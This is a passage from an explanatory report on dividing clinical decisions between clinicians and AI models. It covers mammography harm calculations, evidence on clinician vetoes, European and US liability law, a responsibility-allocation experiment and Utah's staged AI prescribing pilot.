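| Better model | 8,000 women, 4 cancers | 1,850 women, 36 cancers | 150 women, 60 cancers |
| Very strong model | 9,850 women, 4 cancers | 50 women, 4 cancers | 100 women, 92 cancers |

With the early model, even the low-scoring women have a 0.17% chance of cancer, so the radiologist should read all but the 100 women with high scores. With the better model, she should read only the middle group. With the very strong model, even the middle group has an 8% chance of cancer, so recalling all 50 women causes less harm than asking her. The next table gives the total harm:

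| | Radiologist decides all | Model decides all | Best division | Women she reads in the best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 1,896 | 3,570 | 1,513 | 9,900 |
| Better model | 1,896 | 2,090 | 903 | 1,850 |
| Very strong model | 1,896 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

Even the better model does worse alone than the radiologist, yet dividing the cases between them more than halves the harm. Dividing the cases stops helping only when the model is good enough that her judgement isn't worth having for any group of cases.

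Even with the same model, the answer depends on how much worse a missed cancer is judged to be than a needless recall. If a missed cancer counts as only 20 needless recalls, the radiologist's range rises to 0.28% to 14%. The early model should then clear its low-scoring group, and the radiologist, rather than the very strong model, should decide on that model's 50 middle-scoring women. The example also assumes that she is equally good in every group. If she tends to miss the same cancers as the model, she will be less useful among women with low scores than these figures suggest.

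Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best division of work still gave people some of the statements, but a much smaller share, and was barely more accurate than the model alone. The theory of Amin and colleagues, described earlier, predicts the same eventual outcome unless people learn to use models better.

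### Does the clinician need a veto?

The main argument against letting a model decide alone is that a clinician may have information the model lacks, or may notice that it has started making errors after a change of scanner or software. A veto lets her act on that knowledge. But she can use it only on cases she reviews, and reviewing them takes up much of the time that would be saved by dividing cases between her and the model. She will also sometimes overrule correct decisions.

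Suppose the radiologist in the example can cancel the better model's recalls of the 150 women it scored high, 60 of whom have cancer. If she judges them as she would without the model, she prevents 86 needless recalls but dismisses 18 cancers. She will dismiss fewer if she takes the high scores seriously, but preventing that many needless recalls doesn't make up for missing even two cancers, so the veto helps only if she dismisses at most one.

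The later Penda trial gives some evidence of how clinicians use a veto. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

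That is a poor record, although the experts worked from written notes. A clinical officer might reasonably skip a test because the patient can't pay for it or has already had it elsewhere, without recording why. The advice also concerned cases where the tool had flagged a problem with her work, which is where one would expect the most disagreement.

A hospital could limit the veto without abolishing it by letting clinicians add recalls freely but requiring a second opinion before they cancel one with a very high score. The Swedish MASAI trial used a milder rule, telling clinicians to recall women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The hospital could also record each veto and the reason for it, and later count how often the vetoes were right, as Meehl proposed for clinicians who insist that a patient is an exception.

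### Who may decide, and who is liable?

European law leaves some room for a model to decide alone. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions that include explicit consent. The AI Act of 2024 classes medical AI as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Developers must design these high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and disregard or reverse their output, but the Act does not require a clinician to confirm every result. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

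The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defective model can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. Claims against the doctor or hospital still depend on national law.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical AI as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. The FDA can authorise a product to work without a clinician's interpretation, as it did in 2018 for IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. For mammograms, federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret the images, so a model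 cannot clear women on its own.

State malpractice law generally asks whether a clinician met the professional standard of care. She could therefore face a claim for following a model's bad advice or for rejecting good advice, and the standard may change as models become more common. Holding her responsible may seem a good way to make her careful, but an experiment by Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gives little support for this. They randomly assigned physicians to four groups, 96 of whom were in the analysis. Everyone diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answers:

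| What physicians were told about responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility is shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Responsibility depends on the case, with reminders when the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference. The group with reminders did clearly better than the group told nothing, perhaps because a reminder at the moment of disagreement prompts physicians to look again. The lower score under equal responsibility could be due to chance. With only 24 physicians in each group and no real patients or lawsuits, the experiment justifies testing such reminders in clinics but is too limited to justify rewriting liability law.

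Utah is testing a gradual transfer of decisions. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physician review loosens in stages:

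| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

Physicians have a veto only in the first stage. After that, they can find and correct a mistake, but they can't stop the patient from receiving the prescription.

The numbers of patients are large enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If physicians found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they found none among 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes do little lasting harm. A similar scheme for drugs that can kill would need many more patients at each stage before physicians gave up their veto.
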